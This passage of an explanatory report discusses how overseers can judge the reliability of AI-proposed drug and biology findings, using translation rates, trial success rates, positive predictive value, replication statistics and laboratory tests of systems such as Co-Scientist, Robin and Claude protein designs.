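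Ineichen and colleagues consider the choice of reviews their most important limitation. Scientists may be more likely to review translation in fields where some treatments have already succeeded, which would make the percentages too high. Also, for 49 treatments, or 31% of those with a study in people, the first animal study appeared after the first human one, so the animal result can't have been the reason for trying those treatments in people.

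The treatments that won approval did so a median of ten years after the first animal study. At that pace, a drug that an AI system proposes today and a laboratory tests in mice next year would reach patients in the late 2030s, so for years overseers will learn little about today's AI systems from approvals.

### How 86% agreement fits with 5% approval

The same paper reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people. This figure compares the percentage of a treatment's animal studies that were positive with the percentage of its human studies that were. If 80% of a drug's animal studies and 69% of its human studies were positive, the ratio would be 0.86, or "86%". Ineichen and colleagues calculated this ratio for each of 62 treatments with at least five animal studies, then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The result does not mean that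 86% of treatments that work in animals also work in people. It is easy to misread that way, and Montoliu described it in much those terms.

A high ratio therefore shows that human studies report success almost as often as animal studies do. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials. Many of the early human studies were small and had no comparison group. The team also relied on the original authors to judge whether a study had succeeded, and authors tend to describe their own results favourably. If the results of the animal studies and the early human studies are both exaggerated, they will agree but be wrong. Agreement was almost perfect (0.99) for neurological diseases, yet promising animal results in Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury have led to few treatments.

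Scientists also choose which treatments to try in people. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes an analysis of 101 articles that announced a promising new treatment or preventive measure based on animal data. Only 16 of these interventions were tested in clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. The success rate was 75% among those tested but 12% among all 101. An overseer with a new animal result needs the lower rate, because nobody has yet selected the treatment for a trial.

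Ineichen and colleagues consider two explanations for the steep drop before approval. Strict trials and regulators may be rejecting valuable treatments, or the animal studies and early trials may have been unreliable. They favour the second explanation, partly because treatments drop out as trials become more rigorous. For example, melatonin and stem cells for stroke did well in animals and early trials but have not become standard care.

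### Why approval is an imperfect measure of truth

A treatment that works may still never win approval. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that trials are expensive and that a newer treatment may overtake one still in testing. Sueur adds that manufacturing problems and badly designed trials can also prevent approval. The leukaemia drug could fail for lack of funding. If its patent has expired, other companies can sell it cheaply, so no company may be willing to pay for a large trial.

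These reasons probably explain a minority of failures. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected six decades of published figures and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials never reached the market. On average, 77% of the failures had a biological cause, such as lack of benefit or toxicity. Several of the authors belong to organisations that campaign against animal experiments. However, they counted undisclosed reasons for failure as non-biological, which worked against their case.

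A drug can also win approval without confirming the original finding. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) examined treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, that scientists had tested in rodents and other small animals between 1990 and 2010. Clinical outcomes were available for 83 drugs. Regulators had approved only 3 as new treatments for the injury studied in the animals. Another 4 had approval for that use with some qualification, for instance because a similar drug had come first. A further 29 had approval only for other uses. The success rate is therefore 3.6%, 8% or 43%, depending on which approvals count.

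The third group is a particular problem for AI systems that propose new uses for old drugs. The blood-pressure drug is already approved, but not for leukaemia. A developer could truthfully report that 43% of an AI system's suggestions were "approved drugs", but that figure would not show how many were approved for the use the system proposed.

The rate also depends on the starting point. Conter and Ion (2025) found that 8.3% of projects in commercial drug databases went from the preclinical stage to approval. These databases record drugs in development, many of which a company has already judged worth the expense. An academic laboratory's first positive mouse experiment comes before any such judgment.

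### Cancer drugs from phase I to approval

Clinical trials usually have three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small number of people to find a safe dose and see how the body handles it. Phase II is the first serious test of whether the drug works against the disease. Phase III usually compares it with the existing treatment in a much larger group, and regulators rely heavily on the result.

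In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), Citeline, which sells data on drug development, puts the chance that a cancer drug entering phase I will win approval at 4.7%, compared with 6.7% for all drugs. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs in Japan* (2025) gives a higher figure for cancer drugs in the United States. Of 261 first tested in humans between 2007 and 2017, 27 (10.3%) had won approval. But only 7 had been officially withdrawn, and the other 227 were still in development or had an unknown status, so the final rate is uncertain.

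The newest detailed figures are for phase III. *Tumor-Specific Success Probabilities and Factors Associated With Phase III Trials in Oncology* (Yamamoto, Iwase and Maeda, 2026) examined 824 cancer trials registered between 2007 and 2023. Of these, 43.4% met at least one of their main goals, which the study counted as success. The success rate was 58% for melanoma, 16% for pancreatic cancer, and 28% (7 of 25 trials) for acute myeloid leukaemia, the disease in the invented example. So even a leukaemia drug that has passed phases I and II is more likely than not to fail phase III.

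Success also depended on what the trial measured. Trials that measured how long patients went without their cancer getting worse had almost twice the odds of success of other trials. Trials that measured how long patients lived had about half the odds. A drug can slow a tumour without extending anyone's life, so an overseer who reads that a drug "succeeded in phase III" should check which outcome the trial measured. Trials that selected patients by a biological marker, such as a mutation in the tumour, also did better. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to prefer a hypothesis that specifies which patients should benefit.

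### Have AI-discovered drugs done better?

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, 75 such drugs had entered trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials in 2023. Of the drugs that had finished phase I, 80–90% succeeded, compared with 40–65% historically. In phase II, the success rate was about 40%, close to the historical average.

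Another 2026 review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, attributes the difference to what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, and the results suggest that AI systems are good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on a particular target helps patients, and here AI seems to have made little difference so far. Andreas Bender and colleagues explain the phase I results differently. Most AI-derived drugs used familiar chemistry and acted on well-understood biology, where safety problems were less likely anyway, so the companies' choice of easier projects could account for much of the advantage.

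The phase II comparison is also fragile. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an analysis by PitchBook, an investment data firm, that presents the same 40% as an improvement on an industry average of 29%. PitchBook also noted that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. Four successes in ten would be compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%, a range that includes both averages.

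More recently, the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) compared AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with programmes without AI at companies of the same kind and size, a fairer benchmark than an industry-wide average. According to a blog post by Roland (2026), a research director at IQVIA, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase I over the most recent three years. Roland describes the AI group's advantage as substantial but does not give the comparison group's rate or the number of programmes. The two groups did about equally well in phase II, and too few programmes had moved through phase III for a meaningful analysis.

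IQVIA sells data and services to drug companies, including those that use AI, so it has an interest in good news about the industry. Roland does say that the number of AI-enabled programmes was fairly small and that industry-wide success rates had not changed. The findings agree with the 2024 analysis, which makes them somewhat more credible, although the two may share many of the same drugs. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a page from the consultancy BCG, Jayanth sees reason to expect improvements in phases II and III as well, but this is still a forecast.

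We can infer little from these results about a hypothesis such as the leukaemia one. In most of the programmes Roland describes, AI helped design a molecule, typically for a known target, and in fewer it helped identify the target. The leukaemia hypothesis involves no new molecule, and its weak point is the biology, which phase II trials test. Overseers have no good reason yet to give it better odds in phase II just because an AI system proposed it.

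### Why the rates cannot simply be multiplied

Of treatments tested in animals, 5% win approval, and that rate already allows for unreliable findings. Ineichen and colleagues started from treatments that had been tested in animals, whether or not anyone had replicated the results, so findings that would have failed a replication are among the 95% that never won approval. In the cancer replication project, 43% of positive effects were significant again. Multiplying the 5% by this 43% would count the unreliable findings twice, so the result, about 2%, understates a new finding's chance of becoming a treatment.

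Multiplying the replication rate by the overall approval rate would also assume that replication and approval are unrelated. For example, of 100 treatments with positive animal results, 40 might replicate and 5 might eventually win approval. If the two were unrelated, only 2 of the 5 approved treatments would come from the 40 that replicate and 3 would come from the 60 that don't, which is implausible because a drug that does nothing when other laboratories test it will seldom help patients. At the other extreme, all 5 would come from the 40, so a successful replication would raise the chance of approval from 5% to 12.5%, and a failed one would lower it to zero. The correct calculation multiplies the replication rate by the approval rate *among findings that replicate*, which in this extreme case is 40% of 12.5%, or 5%.

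Even if all 5 approvals in this example went to the 40 treatments whose findings replicated, only 12.5% of those treatments would be approved.

This calculation cannot be done with real data, because the replication and translation projects followed different findings. The cancer project repeated individual experiments from famous papers, whereas Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments, mostly for diseases other than cancer. It may be wrong to combine even two percentages from the same paper. Entwistle and colleagues report that 20% of animal studies led to trials and that 3.6% of drugs won new approval for the tested use. The first figure is a percentage of studies, so a drug with thirty studies counts thirty times, while the second counts each drug once and covers only drugs that had already progressed towards patients.

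Success rates can be multiplied when each rate covers only the drugs that passed the previous step. If 50% of a group of drugs pass phase I, 40% of those pass phase II and 50% of those pass phase III, then 10% pass all three. Filipova and colleagues calculated overall failure rates this way when a publication gave only the rate for each phase.

An overseer who wants a single number should look for a success rate that starts from the stage of evidence the finding has reached. The leukaemia drug has only a result in cells. The two 5% figures start later, one from animal testing and the other from a first trial in people, so the drug's chance of becoming an approved leukaemia treatment is probably below 5%.

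## How likely is a positive result to be true?

If one in ten hypotheses of a given kind is true, a significant result from a good experiment is right about 64% of the time. Small experiments or biased reporting can lower that to 40% or less, and a successful repeat by an independent laboratory can raise it above 95%. The cancer replication project's results suggest that roughly half of the original positive claims were true. All these figures depend on assumptions, especially about the base rate of true hypotheses, which nobody can observe directly.

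### A thousand drugs

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 existing drugs as leukaemia treatments, and 100 of them kill leukaemia cells. A laboratory tests each drug once, with 80% power, and gets a significant result for 80 of the 100 effective drugs. At the usual 5% threshold, it also gets a significant result for 45 of the 900 ineffective drugs by chance.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing | Total |
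|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No significant result | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An overseer who receives one of the 125 positive results can't tell which column it belongs to. Since 80 of the 125 are correct, the chance that this one is correct is 64%. This is the positive predictive value, the probability that a hypothesis is true given that its test came out positive. In general:

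positive predictive value = (power × base rate) ÷ (power × base rate + threshold × (1 − base rate))

The formula divides the true positives by all the positives. In this example, that gives 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.045), or 0.64, so 36% of the positive results are false. The 5% threshold applies only to the useless drugs, so it doesn't make a significant result 95% certain, though people often assume it does.

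With 30% power, the laboratory would find only 30 of the effective drugs but would still have 45 false alarms, so the positive predictive value would fall to 40%. Small experiments therefore miss more real effects, and their positive results are less likely to be true. The twelve-culture leukaemia experiment has a power of about 60%, which gives a positive predictive value of 57%.

The base rate matters even more. At 80% power, a base rate of 20% gives a positive predictive value of 80%, and a base rate of 1% gives 14%. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which made this argument famous, describes a search through 100,000 gene variants for the ten or so that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a barely significant result raises the probability that a variant affects the risk about twelvefold, but only from 0.01% to 0.12%.

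Bird (2021), in *Understanding the replication crisis as a base rate fallacy*, argues that failed replications would therefore remain common in some fields even if scientists stopped all poor research practices. Bird suggests trusting published results less, generating hypotheses that are more likely to be true, or using a stricter threshold. In the example, a 1% threshold would cut the false alarms from 45 to 9 and raise the positive predictive value to 90%, provided the laboratory used enough extra cultures to keep its power at 80%.

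### When negative results turn positive

The figures in the table hold only if the laboratory reports whatever it finds. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but end up as positive findings. An analyst can introduce bias without committing fraud, for example by dropping a culture that looks odd, trying a second statistical test, or comparing the cells on day two instead of day three, and stopping once the p-value falls below 5%.

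If this happens to 20% of the would-be negatives, 4 of the 20 missed drugs become positive, and so do 171 of the 855 useless drugs that had correctly tested negative. The laboratory now reports 84 true findings and 216 false ones, so the positive predictive value drops from 64% to 28%. In the formula, the power rises from 80% to 84% and the false-positive rate from 5% to 24%.

Larger experiments cannot fix this. Even if the laboratory never missed an effective drug and got no false positives by chance, 20% bias would turn 180 of the 900 useless drugs into findings, and only 36% of its positive results would be true. Ioannidis later showed that a finding can be more likely true than false only if the bias is smaller than the ratio of true to false hypotheses. With one true hypothesis for every nine false ones, bias has to stay below about 11%.

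The 20% is an illustration, and nobody has measured it well for AI systems. An AI system can try dozens of analyses in the time a person needs for one, which could make the bias much worse. But software can also log every analysis it runs, which few human analysts do, so an overseer can ask for the log and count the analyses.

### What one replication adds

Suppose a second laboratory repeats all 125 positive experiments, again with 80% power and a 5% threshold. About 64 of the 80 effective drugs pass again, but only about 2 of the 45 useless ones do. A drug that passes both tests therefore has about a 97% chance of being effective.

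Calculating with odds gives the same result. After the first experiment, the odds that the drug works were 80 to 45, or about 1.8 to 1. An effective drug is 16 times as likely as a useless one to pass the second test (80% against 5%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 16, to about 28 to 1. If the second result must also point in the same direction as the first, only half of the false alarms count, and the probability that the drug works rises to 98%.

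A successful replication with 30% power multiplies the odds that a finding is true by only 6. A failed replication with 80% power lowers the probability that it is true from 64% to 27%. In the last example, where the original research was biased, one successful unbiased replication would raise the probability from 28% to about 86%.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the calculation to larger numbers of studies. If there is one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and at least three of ten studies are significant, the hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true when each study has 80% power, and a 74% chance when each has 20%. They warn that these figures assume no bias and full reporting. Three positive studies are much weaker evidence if nobody knows how many negative ones went unpublished.

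The odds rise sixteenfold only if the second laboratory's errors are independent of the first's. Chance errors are independent, but errors caused by a flaw in the method may not be. Suppose 15 of the 45 false alarms occurred because the alcohol used to dissolve the drugs killed the cells. If the same laboratory repeats its experiments in the same way, all 15 will pass again, along with one or two of the other 30. The positive predictive value then rises only to about 80%. A third round would not raise it further, because almost all the remaining false alarms would come from the alcohol, and repetition cannot remove those.

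Real laboratories have this problem too. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays* (2019), Niepel, Hafner and colleagues had five research centres test eight drugs on one line of breast cells. One centre sent the others identical cells, drugs and instructions. Repeats within that centre agreed closely, but the centres' first estimates of the dose needed to slow the cells' growth differed by up to 200-fold.

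One cause was the way the centres counted living cells. Most used a microscope, but one used a popular test that measures ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Some drugs change the amount of ATP in a cell without killing it, so the two methods gave very different results for the cancer drugs etoposide and palbociclib, but similar ones for neratinib. Some image software also counted dead cells as living. Two years later, a newly trained technician at the first centre used fresh batches of materials and obtained results much like the original ones. Such a repeat is good evidence that the original results weren't due to chance or a bad batch, but only a laboratory that measures cell death in another way can reveal a misleading measurement.

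### Working backwards from the cancer project

These calculations started from an assumed base rate, but a known replication rate allows an overseer to reason in the other direction. In the cancer project, Errington and colleagues saw 43% of positive effects replicate, against an expected 87%. A false claim would succeed about 2.5% of the time by chance, because half of the 5% false alarms would point the wrong way. If x is the share of the original claims that were true, then:

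0.87x + 0.025(1 − x) = 0.43

This gives x = 0.48, so about 48% of the claims were true. The project's margin of error for the replication rate (25% to 62%) puts the share of true claims between 27% and 70%.

Ingre and Nilsonne (2018), in *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, did a similar calculation for a project in which 36% of psychology findings replicated. They allowed for differences in power between studies and estimated that 41–62% of the original findings were true. In both fields, the share of true findings was probably higher than the replication rate, because some replications miss real effects.

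The 87% is the weak point because it holds only if true effects are as large as reported. *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values* says that replication effects are commonly half the original size. If true effects are that much smaller, a 43% success rate implies that more of the original claims were true. The table shows how much this matters, assuming for simplicity that all the replications had equal power.

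| True size of real effects, compared with the reported size | Chance that a real effect replicates | Implied share of true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 87% | 48% |
| Three-quarters | 64% | 66% |
| Two-thirds | 54% | 79% |
| Half | 34% | Over 100%, so impossible |

The last row shows that real effects can't all have been half the reported size, because less than 43% of results would then have replicated even if every claim were true. Probably some effects were about as large as reported, some were much smaller and some did not exist.

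Other results from the project can serve as a check. If true effects always point the same way when repeated and false ones do so half the time, the 79% of replications that matched the original direction imply that 58% of the effects were true. But 7 of the 97 replications were significant in the opposite direction, when chance alone should have produced about one. If another 7 were significant in the original direction by chance, only 35 of the 42 successes were real, and the share of true claims falls to 41%. The even spread of p-values among the failed replications is also evidence against the higher figures in the table. A fair summary is that about half of the claims were true, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

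Even a precise figure for the share of positive results that are true would not reveal the base rate. With 80% power, 48% of positive results would be true either in a field where 5–6% of hypotheses are true and nobody is biased, or in one where 21% are true and scientists turn a fifth of their negative results into positive ones. An overseer would want better hypotheses from the first field and more honest analysis from the second. According to *The quest for an optimal alpha*, replication rates suggest a base rate of about 10% in a broad area of experimental psychology, and perhaps less in parts of biomedicine. So 10% is a reasonable figure for a worked example, but it was not measured on AI systems.

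### Why significant effects look too large

In an experiment like the leukaemia one, with six cultures per group and the same scatter, a measured drop in living cells has to be about 35% or more to count as significant. If a drug's true effect is a 20% drop, most experiments on it will measure something near 20% and miss that threshold. The few significant results will show a drop of at least 35%, exaggerating the drug's effect by at least three-quarters.

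This happens even without misconduct. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020), in *Science is not a signal detection problem*, point out that significant results must overstate effects on average whenever power is below 100%. Some shrinkage in replications is therefore inevitable and not alarming by itself. The amount of shrinkage to expect depends on the field. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated literatures that published only significant results. Published effect sizes were close to correct when most of the effects studied were large, but the typical published effect could be up to 15 times too large when most were close to zero and scientists often biased their results. The 85% shrinkage in the cancer project is hard to explain unless many of the real effects were tiny or absent.

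An overseer must also decide whether "true" should include effects too small to help a patient. Wilson and colleagues argue that very large experiments would fill the literature with such effects. They would treat a finding as provisional until an independent laboratory has measured the effect precisely and found it large enough to matter. In their view, scientists have to judge what counts as large enough, and no statistical test can do this for them.

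In *The Quantification of Replicability*, Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026) propose that scientists choose the smallest effect they care about and then report the probability that the real effect exceeds it. In their example, two studies of one question give very different probabilities, one close to 100% and the other 50%, while two studies of another question give similar ones, 88% and 83%. Pooling each pair gives nearly the same result, 81% and 80%, but an overseer should find out why the first two studies disagree before assuming that the effect will hold elsewhere. For the leukaemia drug, a useful question would be how likely it is to kill at least 20% of the cells at a dose patients can tolerate.

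### Is the argument circular?

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis (2005) that false findings are more common than many people think, but not that he had proved most findings false. In their view, his conclusion largely followed from his assumptions. In his examples, a positive result had at least a 50% chance of being true only for the kinds of study that he had given at least a 50% chance before the study began.

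Ioannidis (2007) replied that the chance of a positive result being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in the examples, depending on the kind of study, and that strong studies could still be convincing under the model. This answers the objection that no evidence could be convincing, but the base rates are still guesses, and they have a large effect. *Are most published research findings false?*, a study of psychology papers from 1975 to 2017, estimated that 7% of significant findings would be false if half of all hypotheses were true, and 42% if a tenth were, even without biased analysis. An overseer should therefore run the formula with several base rates. If the decision changes between base rates of 5% and 20%, the formula isn't enough to settle it.

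Goodman and Greenland also objected that the model treats all significant results alike. Of 900 useless drugs, about 45 would give a p-value below 0.05 but only about one would give a p-value below 0.001, so a result below 0.001 is much stronger evidence that a drug works. Ioannidis replied that the formula works with any threshold, and that nearly half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Both points are useful to an overseer, who can usually look up the p-value. The leukaemia drug's p-value of 0.03 is in this weaker range.

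They also disagreed about whether findings become less reliable as more teams study the same question. Ioannidis had claimed that they do, but Goodman and Greenland countered that more teams produce more false positives, not a higher proportion of them. Goodman and Greenland were counting every positive result. If ten laboratories each test all 1,000 drugs, 64% of their positive results are still correct. Ioannidis was calculating the chance that a finding is true when at least one team reports it. If an overseer knows only that at least one laboratory got a positive result for a drug, that drug has just a 22% chance of being effective, because 361 of the 900 useless drugs would test positive in at least one laboratory, so the overseer needs to see all ten results.

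Another criticism is that hypotheses aren't simply true or false, since effects come in all sizes. To test whether this undermines the argument, Neves and colleagues repeated the calculation with a continuous range of effect sizes, counting a hypothesis as true if the effect was larger than half the typical scatter between individual measurements. Ioannidis's conclusions mostly held. For a well-run clinical trial, the chance that a positive result was true fell from 85% to 76% when most effects were small, because good trials also detect effects just below the cut-off. For small exploratory studies of disease in populations, it stayed at about 12%.

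The best evidence against the claim that *most* findings are false comes from clinical trials. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) collected p-values from the abstracts of about 6,000 trials in five leading journals. From the pattern of significant p-values, it estimated that 30% of all the tests were significant before journals selected what to publish. If so, at most about 13% of the significant results were false (margin of error 8% to 21%), which is close to what Ioannidis predicted for good trials. But trials usually test treatments that have already survived years of research, whereas many preclinical experiments are the first test of an idea.

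### Which human findings is an AI finding most like?

The available figures differ so much that the choice of comparison group can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

| Kind of positive finding | Estimated chance that it is true | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials in leading journals | At least 87% | Schimmack and Bartoš, from published p-values |
| Effects in prominent cancer biology papers | About 48% | Calculated from the replication rate |
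| Small but well-run early clinical trials | 23% | Ioannidis, from assumed base rate, power and bias |
| Large exploratory studies of disease in populations | 20% | Ioannidis, from assumptions |
| Searches through thousands of genes | 0.1–0.15% | Ioannidis, from assumptions |

An overseer should look for findings by human researchers that came from the same kind of experiment and went through similar selection. It matters little that a language model wrote the report. For the leukaemia drug, the cancer biology papers are the closest match, because they include many experiments on cancer cells. But those papers had passed peer review at prominent journals, and their effects in cells were usually larger, so the starting figure for the drug should be well below 48%. If the AI system had tested thousands of compounds and reported the one with the lowest p-value, the search through thousands of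 genes would be a closer match, and the starting figure would be far lower.

A narrower group resembles the finding more closely but contains fewer cases. For instance, only 25 of the cancer project's positive effects with suitable numerical data came from animals. An overseer who also limited the group to leukaemia, a particular type of drug and a particular test would soon have no cases left. Starting with a broad group and adjusting for obvious differences is usually better.

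Once independent laboratories have tested some of an AI system's findings, its own record should gradually replace the human figure. The beta-binomial model is a simple way to do this. It treats the starting figure as if it came from a number of imaginary earlier cases and then adds the real ones. Since nobody can observe directly whether a finding is true, the record has to count how many findings replicated. The human evidence suggested a 20–45% chance of a successful replication, so an overseer might start at 30% and give this the weight of ten cases, or three successes and seven failures. The estimate is then:

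(3 + findings replicated) ÷ (10 + findings tested)

Suppose 60% of the AI system's findings replicate.

| Findings tested | Replicated | Estimate for the next finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 6 | 45% |
| 40 | 24 | 54% |
| 200 | 120 | 59% |

After ten tests, the record and the starting figure count equally, so the estimate is 45%, halfway between the starting 30% and the observed 60%. The system's long-run rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 67%. Giving the starting figure a weight of ten is a judgement about how much AI systems differ from the human comparison group. It implies that, before any tests, a long-run rate below 7% or above 60% would be surprising. An overseer who expected AI systems to perform much like human scientists might use a weight of 50, and six successes in ten would then raise the estimate only to 35%.

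The record is useful only if it includes every finding that a laboratory tested, or a random sample of them. The cases should also be reasonably independent, since ten drugs that went through the same faulty cell test can all succeed because of one mistake. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the old record becomes weaker evidence. The overseer could, for example, count each old case as half a case, which would lower the estimate after ten tests from 45% to 40%. A record built on cell experiments should also be given little weight when the system reports its first result in mice.

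## How have AI-proposed hypotheses done in laboratory tests?

AI systems have proposed drugs that slow leukaemia cells, prevent scarring in miniature livers and help retinal cells clear waste. One system has also designed hundreds of proteins that attach to a chosen target. These cases show that AI-proposed hypotheses can pass a first experiment, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Most involve fewer than twenty tests, people usually chose which proposals to test, and no independent laboratory appears to have published a replication of any of them. The protein designs have been tested much more, with outside laboratories testing 1,320 of them, but attaching to a target is a far narrower achievement than treating a disease.

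### Drugs for leukaemia and breast cancer

In a real version of the leukaemia example, researchers asked Google's Co-Scientist for an existing drug to repurpose for acute myeloid leukaemia, with doses that a laboratory could test. The drug had to slow the growth of leukaemia cell lines, particularly MOLM-13. Some of the system's suggestions, such as binimetinib and pacritinib, already had preclinical evidence, while others, such as KIRA6 and leflunomide, were new for this disease. Specialists picked five drugs for testing, and Gottweis and colleagues found that three were active against leukaemia cells.

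Summaries of the work disagree about how many candidates the five came from, but a specialist chose them, so they were not a random sample of Co-Scientist's ideas. The result supports the claim that these three drugs act on leukaemia cells in a dish. Where a drug already had preclinical evidence, a positive test also partly confirms earlier work by human scientists. That makes the result more believable, but weaker evidence that the AI system can find something new.

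Ross King's team at the University of Cambridge published a similar test of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in 2025. The team asked it for pairs of approved non-cancer drugs that would be more effective together than their separate effects would suggest. The pairs had to act against a line of breast cancer cells but spare a line of non-cancerous breast cells, which helps to exclude drugs that poison all cells. Of the first 12 pairs tested, 3 had higher synergy scores than the positive-control drug pairs. The team then gave GPT-4 these results and asked for more pairs, and 3 of the next 4 had positive synergy scores.

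The rise in GPT-4's hit rate from 25% in the first round to 75% in the second doesn't show that it learned from the first, because the two rounds had different standards. To count as a success, a pair had to beat the positive controls in the first round but needed only some synergy in the second.

### A small contest with a specialist

Neither of these results shows whether the AI system chose better than a person would have. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison on a very small scale. Liver fibrosis is scarring caused by long-term damage, and few treatments exist. The team asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which switch genes on or off without altering the DNA sequence, might contribute to the scarring. The system suggested blocking three kinds of protein: HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. Gary Peltz, one of the authors,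 then chose two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The researchers tested drugs against all five targets in organoids, tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. They added each drug with TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring, and compared the results with untreated organoids and with organoids that received TGFβ alone. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, prevented the scarring without harming the cells, and so did all three BRD4 drugs. The DNMT1 drug failed and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets also failed.

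Co-Scientist was right about two of its three targets, and Peltz, the specialist, was right about neither of two. This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better. If it had been given three of the five targets at random, it would have had a 30% chance of getting both successful ones. Peltz's targets were also tested with only one drug each, whereas BRD4 was tested with three, which gave it more chances to succeed. Peltz was only one specialist, and Peltz's co-authors on the paper included Google staff.

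The organoid result is also not decisive because it contradicts earlier animal results. Peltz had chosen EZH2 partly because drugs that block it reduced liver scarring in two kinds of mice. Guan and colleagues argue that animal models of this disease are poor, and note that many drugs with promising preclinical results have failed in trials. They may be right, but their experiment did not test whether organoids predict patient outcomes any better. It also tested whether the drugs prevent scarring, since each drug was added at the same time as the cause of the scarring, while patients usually need a drug for scars they already have.

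### Robin and the 7.5-fold effect

FutureHouse's Robin had a larger role because it analysed the measurements as well as proposing the drugs. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease. It chose one involving certain cells at the back of the eye, which swallow waste from the light-sensing cells but do so less well in this disease. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might help, and ranked them.

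The researchers tested the top five. A compound called Y-27632 made the cells engulf more material, and Robin used the results to propose further drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, a drug from the same family as Y-27632 that Japan has approved for glaucoma. The comparison cells received the solvent without the drug, a precaution missing from the invented leukaemia experiment, where the alcohol rather than the drug might have killed the cells.

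Robin's analysis found that ripasudil multiplied the cells' uptake by 7.5. A human scientist who analysed the same measurements found that it multiplied uptake by 1.75. The only difference in method that Ghareeb and colleagues describe is that the human scientist also subtracted background fluorescence. They call this background minimal, so subtracting it doesn't obviously explain the gap. Because both analyses found an increase, an overseer could reasonably accept that ripasudil increased uptake in this experiment, but set aside the 7.5 figure until someone had traced the difference, which would not require a new experiment.

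The comparison between the two drugs is also uneven, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. The researchers acknowledge that only tests at several doses could show which is stronger. They also gave the cells fluorescent beads, because those were available, instead of real waste such as the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested. The 2025 experiment therefore supports the claim that ripasudil, at one dose, made a line of retinal cells take up more beads over a few hours. The abstract nevertheless describes ripasudil as a "novel treatment" for the disease.

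Nature published the work in May 2026. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) reports that the published version includes validation in retinal stem cells taken from people and a second drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and which nobody has yet given to humans. An effect in a second type of cell makes it less likely that the first result was a quirk of one cell line. But the same team did both experiments, and neither involved an eye or a patient.

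### Why a binder is easier to verify

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it or changing what it does. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) described a test of whether Claude models could design small proteins, called binders, that attach to a given target. After an initial prompt, two models worked for one or two days without scientific guidance. They chose where on each target to attach, ran publicly available protein-design software, and selected the 30 most promising designs for each target in each session. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins.

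Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound their targets. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. The exception was maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface offers few places to bind. None of the 90 designs for it counted as a binder, although one gave a weak but repeatable signal.

The outside companies could settle each of these claims directly, because a binder only has to attach to its target. A laboratory can bring the two purified proteins together and measure how tightly they bind. Binding strength is a standard physical quantity, and the same procedure works for hundreds of designs at once. By contrast, the claim that ripasudil treats blindness depends on several others: that poor waste removal drives the disease, that beads are a fair substitute for waste, that the drug reaches the right cells at a sufficient dose, and that clearing the waste preserves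 sight. Even if a laboratory confirmed the bead result, the treatment could still fail if any of these claims were false.

Binding tests can also mislead. Anthropic left one of its 16 selected targets out of its results because the target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, so nobody could tell which designs had really worked. The exclusion was sensible, and the company disclosed it, but counting that target as a failure would change the result from 14 of 15 to 14 of 16.

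A high score for targets is easier to achieve than a high score for designs, because only one design has to bind for a target to count as a success. If 10% of designs work, a batch of 30 will contain at least one binder 96% of the time, so a designer with that ordinary hit rate could succeed against 14 of 15 targets if all were equally difficult. The hit rates for individual targets actually ranged from 0% to 90%, so success against a target that experts have failed on is more informative than the total. One of Claude's models succeeded against such a target, TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation that several successful drugs block. The other model, which is generally more capable, failed on the same target, and Anthropic does not know why.

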